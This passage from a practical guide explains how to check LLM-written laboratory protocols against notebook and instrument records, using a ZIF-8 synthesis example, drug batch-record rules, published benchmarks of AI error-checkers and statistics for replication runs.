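- At 14:10, the centrifuge ran once more. The booking sheet has a colleague's name for that time, so this run has nothing to do with the synthesis.
- At 15:50, the balance log has a reading of 0.310 g with the label of the ZIF-8 vial. The draft mentions only one product mass, 0.230 g.
- At 16:30, the vacuum oven started a 12-hour programme at 120 °C.

The last two differences are related. The chemist weighed the solid after washing it, heated it under vacuum overnight and weighed it again. It had lost 0.080 g, about a quarter of its mass, and most of that loss was probably methanol from the pores. A material with full pores cannot take up much gas, so someone who followed the draft and left the powder to dry in air might measure a low surface area and conclude that the synthesis had failed.

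The vacuum oven came up only when comparing in reverse, from the record to the draft. The notebook entry, "dried", was true and matched the draft, but an unexplained balance reading led to the oven log. Entries like this are worth following up even if they look trivial, such as a second weighing, an extra tube in a photograph, or a fume hood booking on a day when the protocol has no work.

Amounts of material can provide a similar clue. FDA's *Questions and answers current good manufacturing practice requirements records and reports* notes that a well-controlled process should waste about the same amount in each batch, and that unusually high waste may need an investigation. In a research laboratory, a checker can compare the amount of reagent missing from a new bottle with the amount in the protocol. If 3 g is missing and the protocol accounts for 1.3 g, there may have been an unrecorded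 spill, failed first attempt or second addition.

The share of the protocol's claims that the record confirms shows how much of the text is true, and the share of relevant record entries that appear in the text shows how complete it is. A protocol containing only "weigh out 0.595 g of zinc nitrate hexahydrate" would score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second. Reporting only the first number therefore favors short, vague protocols over detailed ones.

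With both readings complete, the corrected procedure is:

> Dissolve zinc nitrate hexahydrate (0.595 g, 2.00 mmol, 1.0 equiv.) in methanol (40 mL). Dissolve 2-methylimidazole (1.314 g, 16.0 mmol, 8.0 equiv.) in methanol (40 mL). Combine the solutions and stir at room temperature (not measured) for 1 h. Collect the white solid by centrifugation and wash it three times with methanol. Heat it under vacuum at 120 °C for 12 h. The yield was 0.230 g (51%, based on zinc).

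The record does not show which solution the chemist poured into the other, how fast they stirred the mixture or how much methanol they used for each wash. The checker can ask the chemist about these details and add the answers, marked as recollections.

### Settling a difference

When the protocol and the record disagree, the record is usually right, but not always. The photograph might show the wrong bottle, or the chemist might have written "1 h" expecting to return to the flask by then, but left it longer. The checker first looks for a second record of the same event, such as the centrifuge times in the ZIF-8 example, and gives more weight to records made automatically at the time. If there is no second record, the checker asks the operator an open question.

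Tracing the source of the wrong value can also point to other possible errors. Suppose the prompts show that the chemist gave the LLM a published ZIF-8 recipe, with a stirring time of 24 hours, as a model for the style. The checker then knows that the LLM copied content as well as style, and has reason to doubt everything else the draft shares with the recipe, including "room temperature", which the lab record could not confirm.

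A difference can end in one of several ways:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The record is right | Correct the protocol |
| The record is wrong and better evidence shows it | Keep the protocol, and add a dated correction to the record without erasing the original entry |
| The operator departed from the plan | Report what the operator did, and mention the plan only if it helps the reader |
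| Nobody can tell which is right | Give both values and state that the difference is unresolved |
| Nobody can tell, and the step is critical | Repeat the step before anyone relies on the protocol |

The third situation causes the most argument. Suppose the chemist planned to stir for 24 hours but stopped after 1 hour because the solution had already turned milky. The LLM's draft gives 24 hours, which matches the plan. The protocol should still give 1 hour, because this laboratory has never made ZIF-8 by stirring for 24 hours. The reason for stopping is also useful, because the next person could watch for the same change.

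Each decision needs a short note with the old value, the new value, the evidence, the date and the name of the person who decided. Without the note, someone who later compares the protocol with the published recipe may mistake the new time for an error and change it back to 24 hours.

A correction often affects other lines, as correcting the hydrate changed the ratio and the yield, so the checker should recalculate everything that depends on the changed value. Editing the affected lines by hand is better than having the LLM rewrite the whole protocol.

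### When several runs differed

Laboratories rarely make something only once. Suppose the chemist makes two more batches of ZIF-8 with the same amounts:

| Run | Stirring | Methanol washes | Heating at 120 °C under vacuum | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 h | 3 | 12 h | 51% |
| B | 2 h | 3 | 12 h | 55% |
| C | 1 h | 2 | 6 h | 58% |

An LLM that condenses the three notebook pages could easily write that the chemist stirred the mixture for 1 h, washed the solid three times, heated it for 12 h and obtained a 58% yield. Every value is in the record, but they come from different runs, and nobody has carried out that procedure. The 58% yield, from run C, may be higher only because the product contained more methanol after fewer washes and less time in the oven.

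If the reported surface area came from run A, the protocol should describe run A using only that run's values. The checker can label every claim with its run number and reject any procedure that mixes runs. The checker should also reject averages, because a mean stirring time of 1 h 20 min would describe none of the three batches.

A range is acceptable if the lab has tested both ends and both products were good enough. Runs A and B differ only in the stirring time, so they could support "1 to 2 h". Run C does not justify adding "two or three washes" and "6 to 12 h" of heating. Two options at each of k steps allow 2<sup>k</sup> combinations, so these three steps would allow eight, and the lab has tried only three. Someone could follow the protocol by stirring for 2 h, washing twice and heating for 6 h, a combination the lab has not tried.

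Chemists have long used a general procedure to write up related experiments. The University of York describes it as one text for a whole group of compounds, followed by short entries with the yield and appearance of each. This saves space, but it also implies that every compound in the group was made the same way. If one of them needed a second column or an extra hour, its entry should include that difference, which the checker can find only by comparing the procedure with the record of each run.

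A recent project shows how many versions a procedure can go through in a month. Google DeepMind and Molecule.one combined the LLM Gemini 4 with Maria, an AI platform that directs Molecule.one's automated chemistry laboratory. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* dates the announcement to 30 November 2026 and describes the result as a new one-pot process, in which all the reactions take place in the same vessel. The process removes a nitrogen atom and joins two common building blocks through carbon.

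Сизов (2026) gives the sequence of events in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian report drawing on TechCrunch's interviews. The AI system produced the idea and a detailed plan within three days of the start on 2 October. On 12 October it spent 30 minutes working out how to run 384 experiments, and human chemists then adjusted the plans. The first set mostly failed because nearly all the mixtures contained two incompatible ingredients, a problem neither the chemists nor the AI system had noticed beforehand. One experiment without the troublesome ingredient worked. After some experiments of their own, the chemists had the system plan another automated set with that ingredient changed, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last sets, six of seven succeeded.

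A protocol for the finished reaction should therefore match the records of the late runs. The original plan is a poor guide to those runs because people amended it before the first run and changed an ingredient afterward. The success rate of 6 out of 7 also applies only to the conditions of that set. A write-up that combined it with the range of starting materials from another set would be the same kind of blend as the 58% yield of ZIF-8.

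A match between the procedure and the record is not evidence that the chemistry is sound. In the failed experiments, if the robot dispensed what the amended plan called for, a line-by-line comparison would have confirmed every amount, including those of the two ingredients that did not work together.

The team also reported that the AI system had misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. So when a citation is the only evidence for a claim, the checker has to find the relevant passage in the paper before marking the claim as confirmed. The paper should support the specific value, for the same material and at a similar scale.

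Сизов describes no line-by-line audit of the AI system's procedures against the lab record. He reports where people intervened and which problems they found, but not how many statements in a written procedure differed from what the robots and chemists did. The error counts for reconstructed sequencing protocols don't measure this, because they come from comparing AI outputs with published documents rather than with a notebook.

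### Batch record review in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have long had to make this kind of comparison. In the US, eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978), section 211.188 of Title 21, requires a separate record for each batch. The record starts with an accurate copy of the approved procedure, which someone has checked, dated and signed. The manufacturer then documents every significant step, including the date, main equipment, exact batch of each ingredient, weights, test results and yield at suitable stages. The record must identify who carried out each step and who supervised or checked it. For steps done by automated equipment, it must identify who checked them.

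Before production starts, one person prepares and signs the approved procedure, and a second person independently checks and signs it. Errors in the text and errors in following it are therefore found at different times, usually by different people.

After production, section 211.192 of the eCFR, *Production record review*, requires the quality control unit to review the records against the written procedures before the manufacturer releases the batch. The unit must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside the limits, even if the batch has already left the factory. The investigation must extend to other batches and products that the same problem may have affected, and the conclusions and any follow-up must be recorded in writing. The eCFR also gives the unit authority to reject the product.

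Most of this also applies in a research laboratory. The rule about other batches is especially useful for AI-written protocols. If an LLM took a stirring time from an example in its prompt, and the lab used the same prompt for five other protocols, the checker should examine those five as well.

Explaining a discrepancy seems to be harder than finding one. *Production Record Review*, a trade-press analysis of FDA warning letters to drug manufacturers in the year to September 2011, found that the agency cited section 211.192 more often than any other paragraph, for the fourth time. The typical complaint was that the company had not investigated a failure thoroughly. The analysis covered only 39 letters, all to companies with known problems, so it does not show how common the failing was, and its figures are 15 years old. But these companies had a legal duty to investigate and staff assigned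 to do it. A research group with neither can easily list the differences and leave many of them unexplained.

In a factory, operators have to follow a procedure approved beforehand, so a discrepancy between the procedure and the record casts doubt on the batch. When an LLM describes work that is already complete, the description is what may be wrong. If a laboratory uses an AI draft as its plan for the day, the fault could lie in the draft or in the operator's work, and the checker has to find out whether the operator made a mistake or deliberately corrected a bad instruction.

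Laboratories that run AI drafts can borrow the layout of the batch record. They print the draft with an empty space beside each amount, time and temperature, and the operator fills in the measured values while working. Much of the reconciliation is then complete by the end of the run. The spaces should be empty because an operator in a hurry may accept a prefilled target value. The form also needs room for anything the draft omits. A form made from the ZIF-8 draft would have had a space for drying but none for the vacuum, the 120 °C or the 12 hours.

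## Using AI models as checkers

Checking a protocol against the lab record by hand is slow, so a laboratory may want to give some of the work to an LLM. It can ask the model to flag steps that look wrong, repair them, or compare the protocol with the record. Flagging carries the least risk because a person still decides what to do about each flag. A model that repairs a protocol can introduce new errors, and a model that compares it with the record needs access to the logs and notebook pages. Most published tests cover flagging and repairing.

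### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 steps, 10 of which are wrong. A checker flags 16 steps: seven of the wrong ones and nine of the 90 correct ones. Three figures describe how well it did:

- Recall is the share of the wrong steps that it flagged: 7/10 = 70%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that were right: 7/16 = 44%.
- The false positive rate is the share of the correct steps that it flagged: 9/90 = 10%.

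Accuracy, the share of all steps judged correctly, is much less useful. This checker judges 88 steps correctly, while one that approves every step would get 90 right.

Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. If the same checker reads better drafts, with only 10 wrong steps in 1,000, it still finds 7 of them but also flags 99 correct steps. Precision falls to 7/106, or about 7%. Someone who has to investigate about 15 flags to find one error may soon stop taking the flags seriously.

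### Flagging wrong steps

Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, trained a model specifically to find errors in biology protocols. BioPRM reads the request and the whole protocol, scores each step for how likely it is to be wrong, and suggests the type of error. It also gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. There are four types, illustrated here with invented examples:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
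|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation does not suit the procedure | Vortexing cells that must stay intact |
| Object | The material does not suit the operation | Washing a column with the buffer that releases the protein |
| Parameter | A value or condition is wrong | Growing *E. coli* at 73 °C |
| State | Something the step needs is missing or no longer available | Resuspending a pellet that an earlier step threw away |

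To train such a model, the team needed many protocols with known errors. They had LLMs put published protocols into a standard form and create altered versions, and they labelled the steps as right or wrong. Many of the originals came from SciRecipe, a collection of about 12,000 biology protocols assembled by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*.

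Training started from a small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, that had already learned to write protocols, and had two stages. In the first, the model learned from 22,423 correct and faulty protocols to judge steps, error types and whole protocols. In the second, it also saw pairs of protocols that differed in one detail of one step. For each pair, the training minimised

ln(1 + e<sup>−Δ</sup>)

where Δ is the error score of the faulty step minus that of its correct counterpart. The value is close to zero when the faulty step scores much higher and grows when the scores are the wrong way round. The second stage helped only slightly. It raised the F1 score for steps, which combines precision and recall, from 76.4% to 76.9%.

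The test set had 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 were wrong. Shao and colleagues also gave the task to several general-purpose LLMs:

| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 85.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.5% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 41.3% | 8.4% |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 67.2% | 2.7% |

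GPT-6-luna found more than half of the wrong steps, but most of its flags were false alarms. When asked about whole protocols, it rejected 43% of the sound ones. Qwen3.8-flash-next found slightly fewer wrong steps and raised far fewer false alarms, so it would be less annoying to work with.

About 11% of the steps in this test were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, and each model caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, BioPRM's precision would be about 31% and GPT-6-luna's about 6%. Users could lower the score at which BioPRM flags a step, which would find more errors but raise more false alarms.

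The comparison favours BioPRM, which was trained on the same kinds of planted error. The general models had to answer with a single digit, and their scores exclude answers in any other format. A laboratory that lets a model reason at length about each step might get better results.

BioPRM did worst on state errors, finding and correctly labelling only 49% of them, possibly because they made up fewer than a tenth of the wrong steps in its training data. Catching these errors also requires keeping track of what was produced, kept and thrown away in earlier steps, which AI systems struggled to do when reconstructing sequencing protocols.

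The test protocols were short, with an average of between four and five steps and a maximum of seven. Shao and colleagues did not count a missing quantity or optional detail as an error by itself. That was reasonable for protocols that describe only part of an experiment, but it meant a draft that said only "wash and dry" could pass, so the test provides little evidence of how well models find omissions.

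Some labels may be wrong too. Two people with biological expertise reviewed the protocols the team collected itself, but nobody reviewed the altered SciRecipe protocols by hand.

### Repairing protocols

*LabCompiler* tries to repair a protocol before turning it into instructions for people and robots. Its developers planted one error in each of 2,000 biology protocols, 500 of each of four types. They replaced a value or reagent with an unsuitable one, deleted a step that a later step relied on, made two distant steps contradict each other, or made an instruction vague, for example by changing 500 µL of a named buffer to "an appropriate amount of buffer".

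The work also includes 259 protocols with real errors from teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Specialists wrote a corrected version of each. Tests of protocol checkers rarely include real errors, so this collection is one of the most useful parts of the work.

The developers measured how often each system named the right type of error and how well it repaired the protocol. A full repair earned 2 points, a partial one 1 point, and a failed or harmful one none, with the average then scaled to 100. A score of 50 could therefore mean that half the repairs were perfect or that all of them were partly right. The table gives the results for the planted errors:

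| Planted error | Claude Opus 5: type / repair | LabCompiler: type / repair | LabCompiler with memory: type / repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 78.4% / 38.9 | 80.0% / 39.1 | 93.8% / 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% / 25.3 | 49.6% / 30.6 | 64.2% / 35.3 |
| Replaced value or reagent | 79.4% / 61.2 | 78.8% / 54.0 | 85.6% / 63.9 |
| Contradictory steps | 54.4% / 56.2 | 59.2% / 64.0 | 66.8% / 72.4 |

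Claude Opus 5 had the best average of the LLMs that worked without extra software. The "memory" is a set of general troubleshooting notes that *LabCompiler* wrote after attempting 400 other faulty protocols and comparing its repairs with the correct versions. On the real iGEM errors, the notes also raised the share of errors whose type was named correctly from 54.4% to 76.8%, and the repair score from 45.8 to 55.5.

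Vague instructions were the hardest to classify and to repair. Once someone has replaced "500 µL" with "an appropriate amount", the remaining text may not indicate the original volume. Deleted steps were easy to recognise but hard to restore, probably for the same reason.

Repeated checking also does little to recover missing information. In a separate test on 400 protocols, the developers compared a single repair attempt with repeated rounds of repair and checking. The extra rounds raised the repair score by 10.4 points for contradictory steps but by only 1.7 points for deleted steps.

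The relatively high scores for contradictory steps may overstate how well a system can identify which step is wrong. If one step prepares 12 samples and a later one uses reagents for eight, the text shows that the numbers are inconsistent but not which is right. In the planted examples, the altered number was always in the later step, so a system could do well by assuming the earlier one was correct. In a real protocol, the earlier number could just as easily be wrong.

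Every test protocol also contained an error, so the results don't show how often the system would damage a sound one. Three of its rules should limit the damage:

- It changes only what is needed to fix the error, and compares each repair with the original text to make sure that the rest is intact.
- For each change, it records the problem, the evidence and the correction.
- It leaves any ambiguity that it cannot settle to a person, and marks the protocol as unresolved after 12 unsuccessful rounds of repair.

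These are good rules for any AI repair tool, including a chatbot, because they let a reviewer accept or reject each change separately. Leaving a vague amount unresolved may be the right thing to do in a laboratory, but the benchmark would probably give no points for it, so a low repair score can partly reflect caution.

*LabCompiler* calls a protocol "verified" once it passes these internal checks, but states that this doesn't prove the science is correct. It did not test any of the repaired protocols at the bench.

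### AI judges and human experts

Two LLMs, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored the repairs. To check them, pairs of specialists scored 30% of the answers without seeing the LLMs' scores. Across this and the developers' other tests, the LLMs' and specialists' average scores differed by less than two points. This agreement supports the averages, but the LLMs could still have scored many individual repairs wrongly if the errors cancelled out.

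Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, looked more closely at agreement with experts. In their benchmark, AlchemyBench, models write recipes for making materials, and an LLM judge rates the recipes from 1 to 5 on criteria such as completeness and feasibility. Eight materials scientists rated 20 of the recipes, which took them an average of 23 minutes each.

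The overall scores from one version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the three most confident experts and 0.61 with those of all eight, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A later version of GPT-4o had a lower correlation with the three experts (0.63) than with all eight (0.75). Scores based on shared wording had correlations near or below zero, so the LLM judges matched the experts clearly better.

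Correlation is a weak test of a checker, though. A judge that gave every recipe one point more than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but would approve recipes they considered poor. A judge can also rank recipes sensibly while missing a wrong temperature that would ruin the product.

The experts did not always agree with each other either. The three confident experts agreed fairly well on whether a procedure was feasible, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between raters) of 0.70. For all eight experts, the correlation was −0.58, which means there was no consistent agreement. It is hard to tell whether an AI judge is right about feasibility when the specialists disagree.

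These figures are also a poor guide to current judges because they cover only 20 recipes and use models from 2024 and early 2025. A laboratory could still copy the method by having two people score the same protocols independently before comparing either person's scores with an LLM's.

### Checklists and open-ended reviews

How someone asks for a check affects what it finds. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid-handling robot, then reviews its own work. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLabs*, compared two kinds of review. One was a checklist with a separate request to the LLM for each of seven points:

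- Does the protocol add each chemical in as few steps as possible?
- Are solids in milligrams and liquids in microlitres?
- Do heating, stirring and mixing steps last long enough?
- Are the plates the right size, and is each chemical in the right place?
- Are the solvents suitable and their volumes correct?
- Does every transfer between plates have a clear source and destination?
- Does each addition have the labels that the robot needs?

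The other kind of review was a single, open-ended request to find and correct any mistakes, which the system could repeat up to five times. The team tested 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments, with ten runs of each.

The checklist did more to improve the steps, while the open-ended review did more to correct the amounts of chemicals. The open-ended review reduced errors in the amounts by 37% in the simplest version of the system and by more than half in the others, compared with versions that had neither reviews nor calculation tools. This review always used o3-mini, a model designed for multi-step reasoning, even when the weaker GPT-4o had written the protocol. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model rather than the open-ended request.

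*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the open-ended review could also make a protocol less efficient, for example by adding water in several unnecessary steps. It makes sense to use both kinds of review but have the open-ended one only suggest changes.

A checklist can also help people. A systems engineer with long experience of the robot worked with AutoLabs and improved its protocols considerably, but missed some routine settings. The engineer didn't notice that stirring commands were missing in one experiment, or that the stirring and capping commands applied to the wrong plates in another. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when someone is concentrating on the chemistry.

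Human answers did not always help, either. Three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry experiments answered AutoLabs' questions. For the easier experiments, the resulting protocols were less accurate than when the system received only a standard reply to use its best judgement. A checker that leaves ambiguous steps to a person should therefore leave them to someone who knows the experiment.

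### Comparing a protocol with a record

There appears to be no published test of how well LLMs compare a written protocol with a laboratory notebook. The closest test, reported in *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, used video as the record. A scientist filmed 28 experiments containing 421 steps and deliberately made 70 mistakes. An AI agent then compared each video with the correct protocol.

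The agent had a recall of 74% and a precision of 41%, meaning it found about 52 mistakes and raised about 75 false alarms. It detected 91% of omitted steps, but only 53% of steps done incorrectly and 38% of changes in order. It analysed one frame per second, so it missed quick actions such as mouse clicks, and it had trouble identifying which well of a plate the scientist was using. Each comparison took about two minutes and cost less than a dollar.

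The researchers developed and tested the agent in the same laboratory, with models from 2025, so its performance elsewhere is uncertain. Newer models are probably better. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026), general video models given only the instructions scored within a few points of specially trained systems at finding omitted steps in one collection of cooking videos.

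In software research, a project's code is a closer parallel to a lab notebook, because it records what the computer did and the paper describes it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave 22 models papers and their code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two models found 46.7% of the 92 real ones. Models had particular difficulty with details that were in the code but missing from the paper. The lab equivalent is a drying step that appears in the oven log but not in the protocol.

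One reason may be that the models start from the paper and look for each statement in the code. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used separate AI agents to check from paper to code and from code to paper. Recall rose from 58.7% to 75.0%, but precision fell from 91.5% to 74.2%, partly because code contains many details that a paper wouldn't be expected to include. The agents then discussed their findings and filtered out trivial ones, which improved the overall results. Lab records also contain irrelevant details, such as calibration readings and other people's centrifuge runs.

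As in a reconciliation by hand, an LLM should check the protocol against the lab records and, in a separate request, the records against the protocol. For every match, it should give the exact log entry or notebook line.

### When the checker has the same gaps as the writer

An LLM might wrongly write that a protein sample is stable overnight at room temperature because most similar proteins in its training data are. If the same LLM checks the protocol, it will probably approve the statement for the same reason. This is the main objection to AI checkers, and it applies especially to plausible wrong values, which are the hardest for people to notice.

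A model can correct some of its own errors. When o3-mini did an open-ended review of AutoLabs protocols it had written itself, it reduced the errors in the amounts by more than half. These were probably slips, such as a miscalculated volume, that a second attempt could fix. A second attempt is much less likely to help when the model has learned the wrong fact. Self-review failed in the PRISM experiments, where a model approved its own plan even though the plan put plates into closed machines.

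Using a different model for the check is an obvious improvement, but how much it helps depends on how many of the same errors both models miss. If each misses 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors will get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second model adds nothing. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between, because LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same published text. Recall figures for separate models, such as those in the BioPRM test, do not show how much their misses overlap.

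Access to records is a stronger safeguard because it gives the checker information that the writer may not have had. A checker can learn from the centrifuge log, but not from general knowledge, that a chemist stirred a particular batch for one hour. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook that applies this idea to experiments recorded by AI agents. Each stored value had to come from an instrument file or a formula on the server, so agents could not type in their own numbers. Separate checks then looked for changes in the data and for values outside the permitted range.

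Fixed rules also work regardless of which model wrote the text. Sun and colleagues describe a user asking GPT-4o to scale a gel recipe down from 5 mL to 1 mL. The original contains 2.5 µL of TEMED, a chemical that makes the gel set, so the smaller version needs 0.5 µL. GPT-4o gave 5 µL, ten times too much. A spreadsheet or a schema that requires the ratio to stay the same would catch this error every time.

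*BioMARS 2.0* combines an AI writer with a critic that uses fixed rules to look for missing, repeated or reordered steps and inconsistent numbers. The writer and the critic can run on the same LLM, but the rules' results do not depend on that model's judgement. However, the rules compare the text with a plan, so they cannot catch errors in the plan.

### Measuring a checker with planted errors

A laboratory can find out how well a checker works on its own protocols by planting errors in them:

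1. Choose about 20 protocols that someone has already reconciled with the lab record.
2. Make a copy of each and plant one error in it. Include the errors that would do the most harm, such as a wrong hydrate, a missing drying step or a plausible wrong temperature.
3. Give the checker both the altered and the unaltered protocols in random order, without telling it how many contain errors.
4. Calculate the recall for each type of error, and count the false alarms in the unaltered protocols.
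5. Delete the altered copies or label them clearly, so that nobody takes one to the bench.

Ideally, the person who plants the errors did not write the checker's instructions. Otherwise, the test may include only errors that the instructions already mention. An LLM can suggest errors to plant, but a person should choose some too, because a model is unlikely to suggest an error that it would not recognise.

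A small test gives only a rough estimate of a checker's recall. If a checker finds 16 of 20 planted errors, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Even a checker that finds all 20 could still miss one error in seven. Recall for a single type of error, based on four or five examples, is even less certain, though it can show when a checker fails completely on that type.

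Planted errors can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. If the recall is r and the checker finds k real errors in a new set of protocols, the estimated total is k / r. With a recall of 80% and eight real errors found, the estimate is 8 / 0.8 = 10, so about two remain. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which may not be true. Without its memory, *LabCompiler* named the right type for 66.9% of planted errors but only 54.4% of the real ones from iGEM. More errors are therefore likely to remain than the estimate suggests.

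A test like this is especially worthwhile in chemistry and materials science, because most published tests of error-finding use short biology protocols with planted errors. The two largest, for BioPRM and *LabCompiler*, both draw on SciRecipe, so their results are not fully independent. They also score only the text, so a high score doesn't show that fewer experiments would fail.

The laboratory should repeat its test whenever someone changes the checker's instructions or the provider updates the model, since either can change which errors the checker finds.

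## Independent replication from the written text

Testing whether another person can get the result from a protocol requires a new run. This check takes the most resources, so it should come after the desk checks, the hazard review and the reconciliation, which remove many errors using fewer resources.

### Running the test

1. Choose an operator who did not develop the protocol and has about as much training as its intended readers. Someone with far more experience will fill gaps without noticing them.
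2. Write down what will count as success before the run starts.
3. Give the operator the protocol and the documents it cites, but nothing else. The operator has no contact with the developers and sends any questions to a coordinator.
4. Log every question and every guess as a defect in the text, even if the guess turns out to be right.
5. Run controls alongside the procedure.
6. Confirm the identity of the product with a method that could show it to be something else.

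The only exception to the rule about contact is when the operator suspects a hazard. They then stop and get an answer from someone qualified, and the coordinator logs the question.

The invented ZIF-8 synthesis shows why the log is useful. Its corrected procedure agreed with the lab record, but a new operator would still have to make several decisions:

| Wording in the protocol | What the operator had to guess | What the operator did |
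|---|---|---|
| "Combine the solutions" | Which solution to pour into the other, and how fast | Poured the zinc solution in all at once |
| "stir" | The speed | 400 revolutions per minute |
| "room temperature (not measured)" | Whether a cold laboratory matters | Went ahead at 18 °C |
| "wash it three times with methanol" | The volume for each wash | 20 mL |
| "Heat it under vacuum" | The pressure | Used the oven's lowest setting |

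Even if the product turns out well, the developers should fill each gap in the text, because the next operator may guess differently. They should use the record if they can, and otherwise add the value that worked in this run and label it as such.

For this synthesis, the criteria might be a yield of 46% to 56%, a surface area within 10% of the original batch's, and an X-ray diffraction pattern with the peaks of ZIF-8 and no others. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. The yield alone would be a poor criterion because methanol left in the pores adds to the weight.

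Controls help distinguish a bad protocol from a bad measurement. The operator could measure a retained sample of the original batch on the same day as the new one. If both have a low surface area, the instrument may be faulty, or the old sample may have deteriorated. In a cloning experiment, cells that receive an intact plasmid should form colonies, and cells that receive no DNA should form none.

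Once the developers have corrected the text, a different operator has to test it, because the first one now knows the answers.

### Degrees of independence

A replication can be more or less independent, depending on how much the operator's laboratory has in common with the developers':

| Who repeats the work | What stays the same | What a success adds |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | People, reagents, equipment and habits | The result was not a single lucky run |
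| A colleague at the next bench | Reagents, equipment and most habits | Someone else in the laboratory can do it |
| Another group in the same institution, with its own reagents | Some instruments, the water supply and local training | The result does not depend on one bottle or one person |
| Another laboratory with its own reagents and equipment | Perhaps the suppliers | The result survives changes in many things that the text leaves out |

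How much help the operator receives matters separately from where the replication takes place. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, for instance, relied on the original authors to fill gaps in their methods. If a distant laboratory calls the developers every evening, its replication tests the chemistry but hardly tests the text. A colleague at the next bench who has only the text will find many of its gaps, but will not notice that the procedure depends on an impurity in one supplier's solvent. A replication report should therefore state both where the work took place and what help the operator had.

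If an LLM drafted the protocol, the operator should not ask an LLM to fill gaps in it. The LLM would probably supply a typical value, the operator would carry on, and the gap would not be logged as a defect. An operator who does consult an LLM should log the question like any other.

### Organic Syntheses

The journal *Organic Syntheses* publishes a chemical procedure only after a member of its editorial board has checked it in their own laboratory. Danheiser (2025), in *Instructions for Authors*, sets out the rules:

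- Before submission, the authors must carry out each reaction at least twice on exactly the scale they describe. The journal also recommends that a colleague from outside the project try it.
- The checkers must complete at least two successful runs of each step. At least one is on the authors' scale, and none is on less than half of it.
- The yield must generally be no more than about 5% below the authors' figure.
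- The product must be at least 97% pure. The purity must come from the same material as the yield, not from a sample that somebody purified further.
- The journal prints the checkers' yield instead of the authors'. If the editor had to change the procedure, it prints the changed version.

Authors whose yields vary by more than 10% between runs risk rejection, because something they have not identified may be affecting the reaction.

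A laboratory that uses these rules should specify whether its yield limit is in percentage points or relative to the reported yield. For a reported yield of 20%, "5% below" could mean 15% or 19%.

Danheiser also notes that authors often forget to say what is attached to each neck of the flask, what temperature they mean by "room temperature", or what the pressure of a vacuum was. Some report using more material in one step than the previous step produced, which a spreadsheet would catch.

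The checkers test the procedure in another laboratory, but they may ask the authors for advice when they run into problems, so they are not testing the text alone. Even with such detailed procedures, the editors often struggle to obtain the reported results.

Between 1982 and 2005, the journal rejected about 12% of submitted procedures because the checkers could not reproduce the results satisfactorily, according to Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013), which draws on an editorial by Danheiser. By the time of that editorial, the figure was 3% to 5%. From 2010 to 2016, it was 7.5% of submitted articles. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because one counts procedures and the other counts articles, which can contain several procedures.

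Procedures in ordinary journals probably fail more often than this. Authors who submit to *Organic Syntheses* know that someone will repeat their work, and a procedure that succeeds only after advice from its authors still counts as a success. The figures also mostly predate LLMs, so they do not measure how often AI-written procedures fail.

### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a protocol fails with probability p each time someone runs it. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes and no failures, known as the 95% upper bound:

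p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | about 10% |

A protocol that fails one time in four will still pass three runs in a row 42% of the time, so three successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. The two runs that *Organic Syntheses* requires are valuable mainly because they take place in a different laboratory, where an error in the text or a dependence on local conditions is more likely to show.

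The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Three flasks run side by side with the same stock solutions are closer to one run than to three, since a bad stock would spoil them all. It is better to spread the runs over different days, operators and reagent batches. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those tested, so ten successes in winter may be a poor guide to results in a humid August.

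Every failed run should be counted. If nine out of ten runs succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39%, compared with 26% if all ten succeed. Blaming the failure on a bad day and reporting nine out of nine would lower the bound from 39% to 28%.

When the outcome is a number, the individual values contain more information than a count of passes. Yields of 50%, 51% and 52% have the same average as yields of 30%, 51% and 72%, but the procedure that gave the second set is clearly not under control.

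### Recipes followed without extra instructions

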